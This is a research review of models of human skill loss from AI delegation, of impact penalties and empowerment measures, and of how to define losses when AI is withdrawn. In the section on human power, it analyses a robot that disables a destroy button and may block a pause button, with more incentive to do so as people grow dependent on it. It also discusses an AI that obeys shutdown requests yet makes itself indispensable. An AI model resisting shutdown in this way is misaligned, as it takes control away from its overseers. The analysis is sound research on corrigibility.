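A better AI moves the boundary down, so more people end up dependent. If K rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the saddle point moves to a skill of 0.8 and delegation of 0.11. Since the boundary rises with skill, everyone with a skill below 0.8 who delegates more than 11% of their tasks is then heading for the low-skill outcome. That includes a person with a skill of 0.7 who delegates 30%, who would have been safe with the weaker AI.

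People keep delegating more work to the AI until they outperform it. A better AI takes longer to outperform, and in the meantime people delegate more and practise less. If the AI improves over time, people who were on course to keep their skills can also end up losing them.

The loss can stay hidden for some time. At the start, the person who delegates 30% to an AI with a skill of 0.5 has an average error score of 0.327, against 0.36 for an equally skilled person working alone. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for anyone who starts below the AI's level, this advantage eventually becomes a disadvantage, no later than when the same person, working without AI, would have caught up with it. From a skill of 0.4, catching up takes 0.74 time units if the AI's skill is 0.5 and 10.9 if it is 0.9. With the better AI, results can therefore stay good for much longer before anyone notices that people would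 have done better by practising. A trial that ended before the advantage reversed would record only a gain.

This proof assumes that people who practise without AI eventually reach a skill of 1, which is better than any AI in the model. That is doubtful for tasks at which AI already beats the best human experts. On such tasks, assisted performance might never fall below what people could have done alone. Unaided skill would still decline, because the skill equation depends on how much people delegate and doesn't contain K. The organisation would then never see the loss in its results while the AI was running.

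### How much depends on the assumptions

Huang and Vishnoi tried several changes to their model, and two stable outcomes remained in each, although for some changes they have only simulations and no proof. If people overestimate the AI, the low-skill region grows. Random errors in comparing their own work with the AI's blur the boundary slightly. If people learn by studying the AI's answers, their skill does not fall to 0. With K at 0.5, Δ at 2 and this kind of learning half as strong as forgetting, it settles at 0.17. The loop weakens when a good result from the AI requires a skilled user, and it vanishes if the result depends on the user's skill alone.

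All these versions assume that people delegate according to relative performance. If an employer instead fixes the share of work that staff must do themselves, delegation no longer depends on performance, and the model reduces to the first equation, which has a single outcome for each level of delegation. Whether the loop matters in practice therefore depends a good deal on who decides how much to delegate, and on what grounds.

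Competition can also counteract the loop. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models a population whose members copy the working methods of those who do better. As more people use similar AI tools, their work becomes more alike and loses value, which makes AI less attractive. In the simplest version of the model, two stable outcomes can exist only if skill loss favours AI more strongly than this crowding effect discourages it. The effect is plausible for stories or designs, but it probably doesn't limit AI use in routine work such as payroll, where a correct result is no less valuable for resembling those of other firms.

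Frigerio and colleagues also track each person's skill separately. People who keep working without AI stay more skilled than average, so they have less reason to switch to it, and the loop weakens. If people rarely change their habits, the population can split into experts and dependents. Two populations with the same average skill and AI use can therefore differ sharply in how that skill is distributed, which matters for fallback capacity. An office with two experts and two novices might cope with losing AI when an office with four moderately skilled clerks would not.

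Nobody has yet fitted Huang and Vishnoi's model to real people. They demonstrate the method on made-up data and explain that a real test would require recording how much each person delegates, measuring the AI's performance on the same kind of task, and randomly assigning some tasks for people to do alone. Random assignment is necessary because people choose what to delegate and may keep the easy tasks for themselves. Researchers would have reason to doubt the model if a person's side of the boundary did not predict later unaided performance, or if early reliance made no difference among people of equal initial skill.

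### The claimed threshold at 0.85

*The enrichment paradox*, by Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, goes further and gives a level of AI capability at which human skill collapses. With θ, p and K as before, their two equations are

dθ/dt = ℓ(θ + ε)(1 − θ)(1 − p) − fθp

dp/dt = p(1 − p) · [g(K − θ) + hp̄]

Here ℓ is the rate of learning, f is the rate of forgetting, and p̄ is the average delegation in the population. People respond with strength g to the gap between the AI's capability and their own, and with strength h to social pressure. There are again two stable outcomes with a saddle point between them, as long as K is below 1.

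Park, Kim and Han use a small number ε, set at 0.01, to represent what people can relearn from almost nothing through teaching. Learning in their model otherwise requires existing skill, so without ε a person whose skill had reached 0 could never learn again, even after the AI was gone. With ε, the person can recover, but so slowly that the authors describe the dependent state as near-absorbing. Recovery is this slow because they chose a small ε, and none of their fits to data determines its value.

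The threshold comes from simulations of 100 people over 200 time steps. The simulated people began with skills of about 0.8 and delegation of about 0.1, and the AI was unavailable in 5% of the steps. Average final skill was above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. Skill fell most steeply near a K of 0.85, which Park, Kim and Han call the critical threshold. When they varied the other constants, the threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92.

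Their equations contain no such threshold. Full skill with no delegation remains stable for every K below 1, and in their runs that start at a skill of 0.95 and a delegation of 0.02, skill stays near 1 throughout that range. The 0.85 figure is better understood as roughly the point at which people who start at a skill of 0.8 and a delegation of 0.1, with random variation, tend to cross the boundary. A population with a different starting point could have a different threshold. The simulations also depend on "scope", the share of tasks the AI can do, which is missing from the printed equations.

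The simulations also show that a more reliable AI can reduce skill. With K at 0.9, average final skill was 0.13 if the AI never failed and 0.35 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time, because each failure made people practise. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic model of firms that decide how far workers should stay involved in AI-assisted tasks, more reliable AI likewise reduces both the need for human skill and the opportunities to exercise it.

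### The evidence behind the threshold

Park, Kim and Han support their model with data on skill decline, school scores and AI benchmarks. For skill decline, they took one reported figure from each of four fields and calculated the forgetting rate that would produce it. The Polish colonoscopy result, a relative fall of 21% over twelve weeks, gives a rate of 0.02 per week. As they acknowledge, this does not test the model, because one adjustable rate can match any single decline. The calculation also holds delegation constant and leaves out learning.

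Two of the four figures are rough conversions. The 30% loss of spatial memory is inferred from a correlation between memory and the use of satellite navigation. The 38% loss of skill in the average pilot is based on the share of pilots who failed certain tasks, which is reasonable only if nearly all of them could do the tasks before.

The school scores may support the skill equation less than the close fit suggests. Park, Kim and Han fitted the equation to mathematics results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, using 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The fit accounts for 94.6% of the variation with three adjustable constants. The equation also needs a starting score for each country, which is not counted among the three constants. A model that starts each country at the right level can account for much of the variation simply because some countries always score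 higher than others.

This fit uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, but pupils with internet access do not necessarily hand their mathematics to a machine, and the scores predate the widespread use of AI chatbots. Other causes, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, are also plausible. The paper notes that the average score for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was already falling before the pandemic, but by its own figures the average fell 11 points from 2003 to 2018 and another 17 by 2022. Above all, the fit takes internet adoption as given and uses only the first equation, so it cannot show that falling skill leads people to delegate more.

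Park, Kim and Han estimate where current AI falls relative to the threshold by dividing AI scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by human scores, capping each ratio at 1 and averaging them. This gives a K of 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Using a lower published estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result reduces its K to 0.83, so changing one exam score moves it across the threshold. An AI that matched the human scores on all four tests would have a K of 1, and their model would then predict complete dependence for everyone who delegates at all. Four exams are too little evidence for that conclusion, because K in the delegation equation represents how good the AI is at the work people actually hand over, which exam scores measure only loosely.

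Park, Kim and Han say that the evidence supports the decay rates but not the existence of a threshold, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model. The evidence for the rates is also thin. The two-outcome structure is worth looking for because two models with different equations both produce it, but both models assume that delegation and skill loss reinforce each other.

### What one more delegated task costs

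If the loop operates, the effect of delegating one more task depends on how many tasks the person already delegates. Suppose the person in the earlier example, whose skill is 0.4, has 100 tasks a month and an AI with a skill of 0.5. They end up fully skilled whether they start by delegating 20 tasks or 21, and dependent whether they start with 30 or 31. Somewhere around the 24th task, however, delegating one more changes the outcome from fully skilled to dependent. The simplest way to count the loss of fallback capacity, a fixed penalty for every task an AI takes over from a person, would therefore be wrong, because it would treat all three of these additional tasks alike.

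The jump is this sharp only in the very long run. Over a limited time, the skill loss changes more gradually, but it still depends on how long the AI runs. Starting with 30 delegated tasks instead of 20 lowers skill by 0.07 after two time units and by 0.51 after eight. Even with delegation fixed and no feedback loop, the skill lost per delegated task varies. Raising delegation from 20% to 21% lowers final skill by 0.014, while raising it from 80% to 81% lowers it by 0.006, because less skill is left to lose.

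A fixed charge on every delegated task can still change what people do. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, it has the same effect on delegation as making the AI less skilled. If the AI's skill, K, is 0.5, a charge of 0.11 makes people delegate as though K were 0.4. The boundary at a skill of 0.4 then rises from 0.24 to 0.43, so the person who starts by delegating 30% is safe. If K is 0.9, the same charge only makes people delegate as though K were about 0.65, and the same person still ends up dependent.

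A penalty on delegation that matched the resulting loss of skill would have to depend on the person's current skill and level of delegation, the AI's skill, and how long until the AI is withdrawn. A fixed penalty low enough to allow harmless delegation will be too low to protect people near the point where delegation starts to cause lasting damage. Raising it enough to protect them will discourage harmless delegation elsewhere.

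## Why existing impact penalties do not register the loss

A fixed penalty for each delegated task doesn't work, because people can lose a lot of skill or almost none by delegating the same task. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation penalize lost abilities rather than delegated tasks, but they count only the agent's own abilities. The payroll AI can still close the month after the clerks have forgotten how, so its abilities barely change and the penalty is close to zero.

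### The agent's own abilities

Reach(x; y) depends on the best policy available to the agent, and Vᵢ(s) depends on the reward that the agent itself can collect. Suppose one auxiliary reward function gives the payroll AI a reward of 1 for each month closed correctly. With γ at 0.9, its attainable utility is 9.9 both while the clerks are still skilled and after they have forgotten how to do the work. The deviation on this goal is 0, although the clerks' own chance of closing a month correctly has fallen from 0.90 to 0.54.

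If the AI relied on the clerks, for example to explain why the night shift's overtime arrives late, their loss of capacity would lower the AI's attainable utility. The penalty would then count only the part of that loss that hindered the AI.

Relative reachability can also register a little of the loss if designers include the clerks' skill in the description of each state. Suppose a model has only two states, one with skilled clerks and one with unskilled clerks, and the AI could retrain the clerks in 12 monthly steps. With γᵣ at 0.99, the skilled state has a reachability of 1 before the clerks forget and 0.99¹², or 0.886, afterwards. The average fall over the two states is 0.057. If the AI needed only three months, the average fall would be 0.015. The penalty for the same loss is therefore smaller when the AI is a better teacher, even though people would lose that teacher if the AI were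 withdrawn.

Measuring the agent's ability suited the problem these penalties were designed to solve. Turner and colleagues imagine designers who give an agent a faulty reward function, then notice the mistake and correct it, perhaps several times. The same agent has to pursue the corrected goal, so it should not destroy its means of doing so. In their example, a factory robot breaks expensive equipment, and fixing the reward function afterwards doesn't repair the damage. Neither the robot nor the workers can use a broken machine, so the robot's loss is a reasonable proxy for the workers' loss. The proxy fails when people delegate a task to an AI and lose the ability to do it themselves, because the AI can still do it.

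Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, make the same assumption explicit. Their agent receives an extra reward for staying able to complete an unknown later task:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of that task's goal from state s, with γ as the discount factor. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it, so it loses the reward for every later task that needs the vase.

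On its own, this reward would encourage the agent to interfere, as in the sushi test, because a later task might need the food. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by adding an imaginary reference agent that starts from the baseline state. The real agent collects the reward for a later task only once both agents have reached the goal, so it gains nothing by preserving options that would have disappeared anyway. In a world without chance events, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

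The reference agent follows the AI's own best policy for the later task and does not represent a person. If the later task is to close April's payroll and the AI can do that in one step, the AI and the reference agent both need one step, and the extra reward is the same whether or not the clerks have practised.

### Other people's rewards

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, point out that these earlier methods consider only the agent's own future abilities. In their main proposal, the agent acts alone until its task ends, and other people or agents then take over. At the step that ends the task, the agent receives

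α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's ordinary reward, s′ is the state it leaves behind, and each V is a possible value function for somebody else, with probability P(V). The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and everyone else's prospects. One variant replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off.

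A test of the main proposal used a small simulated workshop where two agents each had to build a box and both needed the only key to the factory. With α₂ at 0, the first agent left with the key, so the second could not finish. With a positive α₂, the first agent returned the key before leaving. At higher values, it also carried extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the second agent.

The first agent has stopped acting by the time the others start, so V(s′) measures what they can do without it. In the payroll office, V(s₀) would be 0.90 and V(s′) would be 0.54, so the variant could in principle register the full loss of 0.36. However, the other agents follow fixed policies and neither learn nor forget, so the first agent can take away a key they need but cannot reduce their skill. If the designer assumes that the clerks still work as they did before the AI arrived, V(s′) stays at 0.90.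 To get 0.54, the designer would have to include the clerks' skill in the state and make their success depend on it.

The other difficulty is that the penalty applies only when the agent finishes its task, and a payroll AI's task has no end. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent may avoid finishing to escape the penalty. They prove that it will finish if finishing is possible, it doesn't discount future rewards, and every step gives it a negative reward. An AI that earns a reward for every month it closes does not meet these conditions.

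A version proposed for agents that act at the same time adds the other agents' rewards at every step. In the workshop, returning the key lowered the first agent's total reward from −24 to −25 and raised the second's from −123 to −33, so a weight α₂ of just 0.02 on the second agent's reward was enough to make the first agent return it. But this version counts only what people receive while the AI is running. In the payroll office, the probability of a correct month rises from 0.90 to 0.99 during that time, so this version records a gain of 0.09.

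### Empowerment and bystanders

Another family of measures uses empowerment, or how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Empowerment is the mutual information between the actions and a later state, which is the number of bits you would learn about that state from knowing the actions. A person locked in a room with a key has more empowerment than a person locked in without a key, even if neither wants to leave.

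Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used empowerment to study people whom an AI affects but doesn't serve. They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on grids of 5 by 5 squares and trained the assistant to help only the user. They then calculated the bystander's loss as

D = J(π_ref) − J(π_A)

J is the bystander's total discounted empowerment over an episode, π_A is the trained assistant's policy, and π_ref is a reference assistant's policy. The trained assistant could push or move boxes that blocked people's paths. In one set of trials, it could also freeze the bystander for three steps.

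They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities, and tested two training objectives. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the abilities and the objective. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the rate was 96% if it inferred the user's goal and worked towards it, and 27% if it maximised the user's empowerment. These results support the worry that helping one person can reduce another person's control without any intention to harm, and they show that the choice of objective greatly affects how often this happens.

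They reveal little about withdrawal, however, because the comparison is with an assistant that acts at random rather than with no assistant. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant leaves the box where it is, while a random assistant may move it, so the formula attributes a loss to the trained one, even though the bystander would also have stayed trapped with no assistant. The user and bystander also follow fixed policies, so neither can become less skilled by relying on help. Yang and colleagues leave the study of bystanders who adapt over time for future work.

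Empowerment would be a poor measure of skill even with the AI gone. Suppose a clerk can enter the night shift's overtime in eight ways, each with a different result, and only one is right. The clerk's choice can carry at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of information, whether or not the clerk knows the right entry. Yang and colleagues calculate the information from what people actually do, which can rank an unskilled clerk above a skilled one. A clerk who always picks the right entry scores 0 bits because the choice never varies, while a clerk who guesses evenly among the eight scores 3.

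### Human power while the robot keeps working

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid that problem by measuring whether people can reach goals. A goal g is a set of states in which a person h would have what they want. Their goal-attainment capability, or attainability for short, is

C(s) = 1 if s is in g

C(s) = γₕ · E[C(s′)] if s is not in g and the world continues

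If the world ends outside g, attainability is 0. The discount factor γₕ lowers the value of goals that take longer to reach, and E is the average over possible next states s′. Three policies determine how likely each next state is. Other people follow π₋ₕ, the robot follows πᵣ, and the person follows πₕ(g), a model of how they behave when they want g. Applying the formula step by step gives the chance, discounted for delay, that the person reaches g while the robot keeps acting.

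Unlike the standard penalties, this measure counts people's ability. Its model of human behaviour can depend on the state, so it can include clerks who make more mistakes after a year without practice. But the AI does the payroll at every future step, so the clerks' mistakes hardly affect the result. Ignoring the delay discount, the attainability of a correct month is 0.99 whether the clerks are skilled or unskilled. The measure again records a gain of 0.09 over the office before the AI arrived.

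Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by raising the attainability of each goal to an exponent above 1, preferably 2, summing the results over all goals and taking the base-2 logarithm. Squaring favours goals that people can reach reliably. A correct payroll adds 0.98 to the sum with the AI running, compared with 0.81 before it arrived and only 0.29 in the withdrawn world, where the AI no longer does the work. Heitzig and Potham expect a robot with this objective to teach people useful skills, though they call this an intuition. Such a robot would have little reason to teach in the payroll office, because lessons can't raise attainability much above 0.99 while it does the work itself.

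Dependence does enter one analysis of whether a robot would let itself be switched off. The person has y bits of power with the robot's help and x without it, and the robot can disable a pause button and a destroy button. In most cases it disables the destroy button, since destruction would make the loss of help permanent. It leaves the pause button working unless pauses are too likely or the gap between y and x is too large. With y at 100, x at 90 and the robot's discount factor at 0.99, it leaves the pause button working if the chance of being paused is at most about 1 in 11 per step.

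In this analysis, x and y are constants, so nothing the robot does can reduce what people manage without it. If x did fall from 90 to 80 because people forgot their skills, the highest acceptable chance under the analysis's formulas would be about 1 in 25. A robot that made people more dependent would therefore have more reason to block the pause button, and its objective would still include no penalty for making them dependent.

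In a short appendix, Heitzig and Potham also suggest having the robot assume that it may stop working at any step, temporarily or for good, with a probability greater than 1 − γᵣ, where γᵣ is its discount factor. They say this should discourage the robot from making people too dependent on it, but they do not analyse or test the idea. The condition is stricter than it looks, because if the failure is permanent and γᵣ is 0.99, about half or more of the discounted future falls after the failure, so what people can do alone would count heavily.

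Even then, the robot's estimate would average two futures, one with the AI working and one after it fails. If half of the discounted future comes before the failure, with a 0.99 chance of a correct month, and half comes after, with a 0.54 chance, the average is 0.765, which is 0.135 below the original 0.90. If only a tenth comes after the failure, the average is 0.945, which is 0.045 above the original. The benefit of having the AI can therefore hide the loss of being without it, unless the designer calculates the two separately.

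### Comparing the AI on with the AI off

In 2020, Turner proposed a test that does consider people's abilities without the AI. An AI is non-obstructive if, for every goal P in some chosen set,

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off)

V_P(on) is people's attainable utility for a given goal if they switch the AI on, and V_P(off) is their attainable utility if they leave it off. Both the goals and the abilities are people's. Because the set of goals is broad, designers don't need to know which one people really have.

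The test measures how well people could pursue each goal from the day the AI arrives. For the goal of correct pay, the payroll AI passes, because the office has a 0.99 chance of a correct month with it and 0.90 without it. It could pass even for the goal of keeping the clerks' skills, provided it lets people switch it off, because people with that goal would do so at once and go on practising. The loss arises because people pursue correct pay with the AI's help for a year and then have to manage without it, a sequence the test does not cover.

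Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formalise non-obstruction and prove what it requires. In their model, the AI makes a decision that may influence a person, the person decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI decides how to respond. The AI is obedient if it always shuts down on request. A person is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever they expect, given what they know, to be worse off letting the AI continue. Non-obstruction means that people do at least as well under the AI's policy as they would if it shut down, even when their values and behaviour change.

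They prove that an AI is non-obstructive if and only if it is obedient and ensures that people are vigilant. The result covers all changes in values and behaviour that do not themselves make people less vigilant. For example, a chatbot that manipulates its user and ignores instructions is obstructive, even if it shuts down whenever that would serve the user's original wishes. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would leave them worse off than if it had shut down.

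An AI that obeys shutdown requests can still make itself indispensable, as Carey and Everitt point out. A vigilant person has no reason to request shutdown if it would do serious damage. After the AI has worked in the payroll office for a year, the chance that a month's payroll is correct is 0.99 if the AI continues and 0.54 if it stops. The clerks are right to keep it running, even though it would shut down if they asked.

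| Comparison in the payroll office | Calculation | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI running, against never introduced | 0.99 − 0.90 | +0.09 |
| AI running after a year, against shut down then | 0.99 − 0.54 | +0.45 |
| AI shut down after a year, against never introduced | 0.54 − 0.90 | −0.36 |

Turner's test at switch-on gives a difference of 0.09, and Carey and Everitt's comparison after a year gives 0.45. The AI passes the second test by a wider margin only because the clerks have forgotten how to do the work. The loss of 0.36 appears when one compares two offices with no AI running, one that used the AI for a year and one that never had it.

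Carey and Everitt close this gap with a further condition, caution, which requires that people's expected utility after a shutdown be at least 0. The designer can choose which level of performance counts as 0, the neutral level. If that level is the clerks' original performance of 0.90, the payroll AI falls short by 0.36 and fails. If it is 0.50, the AI passes despite the same loss of skill. Caution therefore detects lost fallback capacity only if somebody has recorded what people could do before the AI was introduced, or estimated what they could have done without it.

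Checking caution exactly also requires knowing people's utility function, and designers who knew that could build an AI to maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest attainable utility preservation and the future-task method as substitutes that need less knowledge. Both encourage small or reversible effects, but they measure what the agent could still do. The payroll AI could incur almost no penalty under either method while leaving the clerks 0.36 below the level that caution was supposed to protect.

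## Defining the world in which AI is withdrawn

Carey and Everitt's caution condition reveals the payroll office's loss only if somebody knows how well the clerks would do without the AI. But "without the AI" can mean that the office never had it or has just lost it.

### Three worlds

In the in-use world, the office adopts the AI and keeps it running. In the never-deployed world, the office never adopts it. In the withdrawn world, the office uses the AI until time T, when it stops. The loss of fallback capacity for a goal g is

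Loss(g) = A_never(g) − A_withdrawn(g)

A is attainability without the AI (unaided attainability). Both values cover the same period, starting at T. Without the discount for delay, the payroll office's loss is 0.90 − 0.54 = 0.36.

The formula combines Heitzig and Potham's attainability with an inaction baseline, the never-deployed world, but no published impact penalty appears to use it.

The difference between the in-use world and the never-deployed world, 0.09, measures only how much the AI helps while it runs. A shutdown would disrupt the office by the difference between the in-use world and the withdrawn world, 0.45, which combines that help with the lost capacity. Even if the clerks had kept all their skills, a shutdown would lower the chance of a correct month by 0.09. If the vendor improved the AI until it never made a mistake, the disruption would grow to 0.46, although the clerks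 would be no worse than before. A fall in output during an outage therefore overstates the loss of fallback capacity whenever the AI was doing better than people would have done if it had never been deployed.

The never-deployed world also differs from the office as it was before the AI arrived. Suppose a clerk retires during the year. If the retirement alone would have lowered the chance of a correct month to 0.85, the loss due to the AI is 0.31. If a year's practice would instead have raised the chance to 0.93, the loss is 0.39, and part of it is skill the clerks never gained.

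### Timing, warning and handover

The date of withdrawal matters because people's skills change while the AI is in use. In the earlier example from Huang and Vishnoi's model, the person who starts by delegating 30% of tasks is 0.20 below the person without AI at time 2 and 0.68 below at time 8. For the person who starts at 20%, the gap grows from 0.13 at time 2 to 0.21 at time 6, then shrinks to 0.17 at time 8 because by then this person delegates less.

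When nobody knows when the AI will be withdrawn, a designer can average the loss over the possible dates, weighted by how likely each one is. If the payroll AI is equally likely to stop after three months or after twelve, with invented losses of 0.10 and 0.36, the expected loss is 0.23. A hospital might prefer to plan for the worst date, since the average can be low even when the loss on one date is dangerously high.

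Duration matters partly because people can wait out a short withdrawal. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten workers and students in South Korea were asked to go four working days without large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and to keep a diary. All ten normally used these models many times a day. Some put tasks off until the study was over, and one gave up organising information because she would usually have asked a model to do it.

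The formula can give a misleading result when people can wait for the AI to return. Suppose the payroll AI goes down for four days, ten days before payday. The clerks wait, the AI comes back, and the chance of a correct month is still 0.99. Subtracting that from 0.90 gives a loss of −0.09, as if the clerks had become more capable. The definition should therefore count only goals that people have to reach while the AI is away. In a three-month withdrawal, the clerks can't wait. If they relearn nothing and each month is independent of the others, their chance of getting all three months right is 0.16. In the never-deployed world it is 0.73, so the loss is 0.57.

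Warning gives people time to prepare. The participants in Oh and colleagues' diary study knew about the withdrawal in advance, and one said she wouldn't have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week. With a month's notice, the payroll clerks could practise on old records, renew the licence for their previous software and phone the colleague who retired. If that raised their chance of a correct month from 0.54 to 0.70 (an invented figure), the loss would fall from 0.36 to 0.20. An estimate of the loss based on planned shutdowns will therefore be too low for sudden ones.

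The definition must also state what the AI does until T. An AI that leaves every fourth month's payroll to the clerks will probably cause a smaller loss than one that does every month's, even if both stop on the same date. The AI's last actions matter too. Carey and Everitt point out that simply switching off a system running an electricity network could be dangerous, and that a system should ideally return control to people responsibly. A payroll AI might leave a list of unfinished tax filings, or it might crash halfway through them. A definition that assumes an orderly handover will underestimate the harm from a crash.

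### How people behave after the withdrawal

Attainable utility normally assumes that the person pursuing a goal acts optimally. An optimal clerk would study the tax rules overnight, search ten years of correspondence for the reason behind the late overtime, and make no arithmetic errors. With such clerks, the withdrawn world might be as good as the never-deployed world, in which case the formula would show no loss.

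A critic of Turner's non-obstruction test raised a similar problem. If the test assumes that people pursue each goal well, an AI can pass it by leaving people in a position where they do well if they act well and arbitrarily badly if they don't. For example, the payroll AI could write a 900-page manual that covers every case. An ideal clerk could use it to close the month's payroll, but real clerks probably wouldn't find the right page in time.

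The diaries give some idea of how real people respond. Participants accepted lower standards in their reading and writing, and several avoided asking colleagues for help because they thought it would be a burden. Others asked, and some found people more helpful than the AI. One participant worked overtime after realising how long it took her to find materials by herself. Oh et al. interpret these difficulties as signs that people had arranged their work around the AI, not as a decline in their skills. The study had only ten participants, no comparison group and no test of performance, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

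Predicting how people would actually behave seems better than assuming they would behave perfectly, because an organisation has to manage with the staff it has. Carey and Everitt's framework allows this, since the person in it can follow any policy, including an irrational one. However, the loss then includes effort that people chose not to make. One participant in the diary study stopped polishing her emails to her professor because she decided perfect English wasn't necessary. Her choice is weak evidence of whether she could have written it.

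A designer could calculate the loss under both assumptions. Suppose optimal clerks would have a 0.95 chance of a correct month in the never-deployed world and 0.85 in the withdrawn world. The loss would be 0.10 for optimal clerks and 0.36 for real ones. This difference would suggest that most of the information needed for payroll is still in the office and that the clerks mainly need practice in using it. Each calculation has to make the same assumption about the clerks in both worlds. Comparing optimal clerks who never had the AI with real clerks who have just lost it would give a loss of 0.41, part of which would come from the mismatch.

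### One system, one provider or all AI

A withdrawal can cover one system, everything from one provider, or all AI. Suppose the payroll office used two assistants from different companies during the year, and either can run the whole payroll. If one stops, the other takes over, and the chance of a correct month stays at 0.99. The chance would also be 0.99 if the office had never had the assistant that stopped, because the other would have done all the work, so the loss is 0. If both stop, the clerks have to run the payroll themselves, and the loss is 0.36.

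Someone who tested the assistants one at a time would conclude that neither had done any harm. A reader raised the same difficulty for Turner's proposal of non-obstruction, which compares what people can achieve with an AI on and with it off. If people replace a missing AI with a similar one, the two cases look almost identical. Turner replied that the "off" case should mean what people could reasonably do by their own power, over a limited time such as a month. For the payroll office, this means removing both assistants, which reveals the loss of 0.36.

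Turner answered another critic with an example in which many systems each do a little harm. Companies deploy one AI after another to maximise clicks on advertisements, and each makes it slightly harder for people to pursue their own goals. Then somebody switches on a weak but well-meaning AI, which barely helps but passes the test because people are already badly off without it. Turner argued that it is a mistake to treat this damaged world as normal, and that the right comparison is with an earlier state, such as the early 21st century.

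The same thing could happen with skills. Suppose ten assistants each take over a tenth of the payroll work, and each lowers the clerks' chance of getting a month's payroll right without help by 0.036. A regulator that ignored any loss below 0.05 would approve all ten, and the clerks' chance would fall by 0.36 in total, to 0.54. The regulator would never see that total if it measured each assistant against the office as the previous one left it.

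Turner's critic objected that a world in which no powerful AI ever existed is harder to define than one in which a single system is switched off, because it is unclear what else would have to be missing. Even in the payroll office, "all AI" might include the spam filter, the bank's fraud checks and the software that reads scanned timesheets. An early date is also an awkward baseline for skills, because clerks from 2005 would know the tax rules of 2005, not today's. A written list of the excluded systems avoids both problems, because the never-deployed world then has today's tax rules and staff who have worked under them, but none of the listed systems.

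The list should include any other AIs that a listed system has put to work. Under Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown, an agent that stops but leaves subagents running has not shut down. The list should also group systems that are likely to fail together. Two assistants from different companies are poor substitutes for each other if both run in the same data centre, because one power failure would stop both.

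### Dividing a shared loss

If both assistants contributed to the loss of 0.36, a designer who wants to penalise each for its share needs a rule for dividing it. Since both assistants stop, the designer has to ask what would have happened if the office had used only one of them or neither. There would be no loss with neither, but the loss would still be 0.36 with only one, because the office would have relied on it all year.

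Leave-one-out measures how much smaller the loss would be if a particular assistant had never existed. The result is 0 for each, because the other would have done the same damage. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average what each assistant adds to the loss over every order in which the assistants could arrive. The first to arrive adds 0.36 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.18. A third rule divides the loss in proportion to how much practice each assistant took away from the clerks. The assistant that took away nine of the twelve months gets 0.27, and the one that took away three gets 0.09.

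| Rule | Assistant used for nine months | Assistant used for three months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Share of displaced practice | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Under the leave-one-out rule, a company whose product is the only one of its kind is responsible for the whole loss, but it can escape the penalty once a competitor offers something similar. The rule then gives neither company a reason to have its assistant leave work to the clerks. This makes it a poor choice for markets where many similar assistants compete.

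Shapley values always divide the full loss, but they reward joining a crowded market. Each assistant would be responsible for 0.12 if there were three interchangeable assistants, and for 0.036 if there were ten. Shapley values also don't depend on how much the office used each assistant. Calculating them would require estimating the loss for every combination of assistants the office might have had, which is 1,024 combinations for ten assistants.

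Dividing the loss by displaced practice assigns less of it to assistants that leave more of the work to people, and it requires only records of who did what. Its weakness is that it assumes every month of missed practice does equal damage. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the harm from delegating one more task depends on how skilled the person still is and how much they already delegate. If the clerks had forgotten nearly everything by the ninth month, the assistant that took over for the last three would be assigned a quarter of the loss despite having caused very little of it.

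Displaced practice seems the most useful of the three for a penalty meant to change how each assistant behaves, because an assistant can reduce its share by doing less of the clerks' work. Weighting each month by how much skill the clerks lost in it would correct part of the error, if the office tests them often enough to measure the loss.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Most real withdrawals have covered one product for a few days or weeks. The best studied began on 1 April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted about four weeks. Economists studied its effects using public records of programmers' activity on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

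*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France around the time of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of a program on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

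Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used a larger sample and different measures and reached a different result. They followed more than 36,000 GitHub users for four working days before the ban and four after it began, and found no overall effect on whether users produced any code on a given day. Less experienced users, who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce code, from a base of 23%, possibly because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

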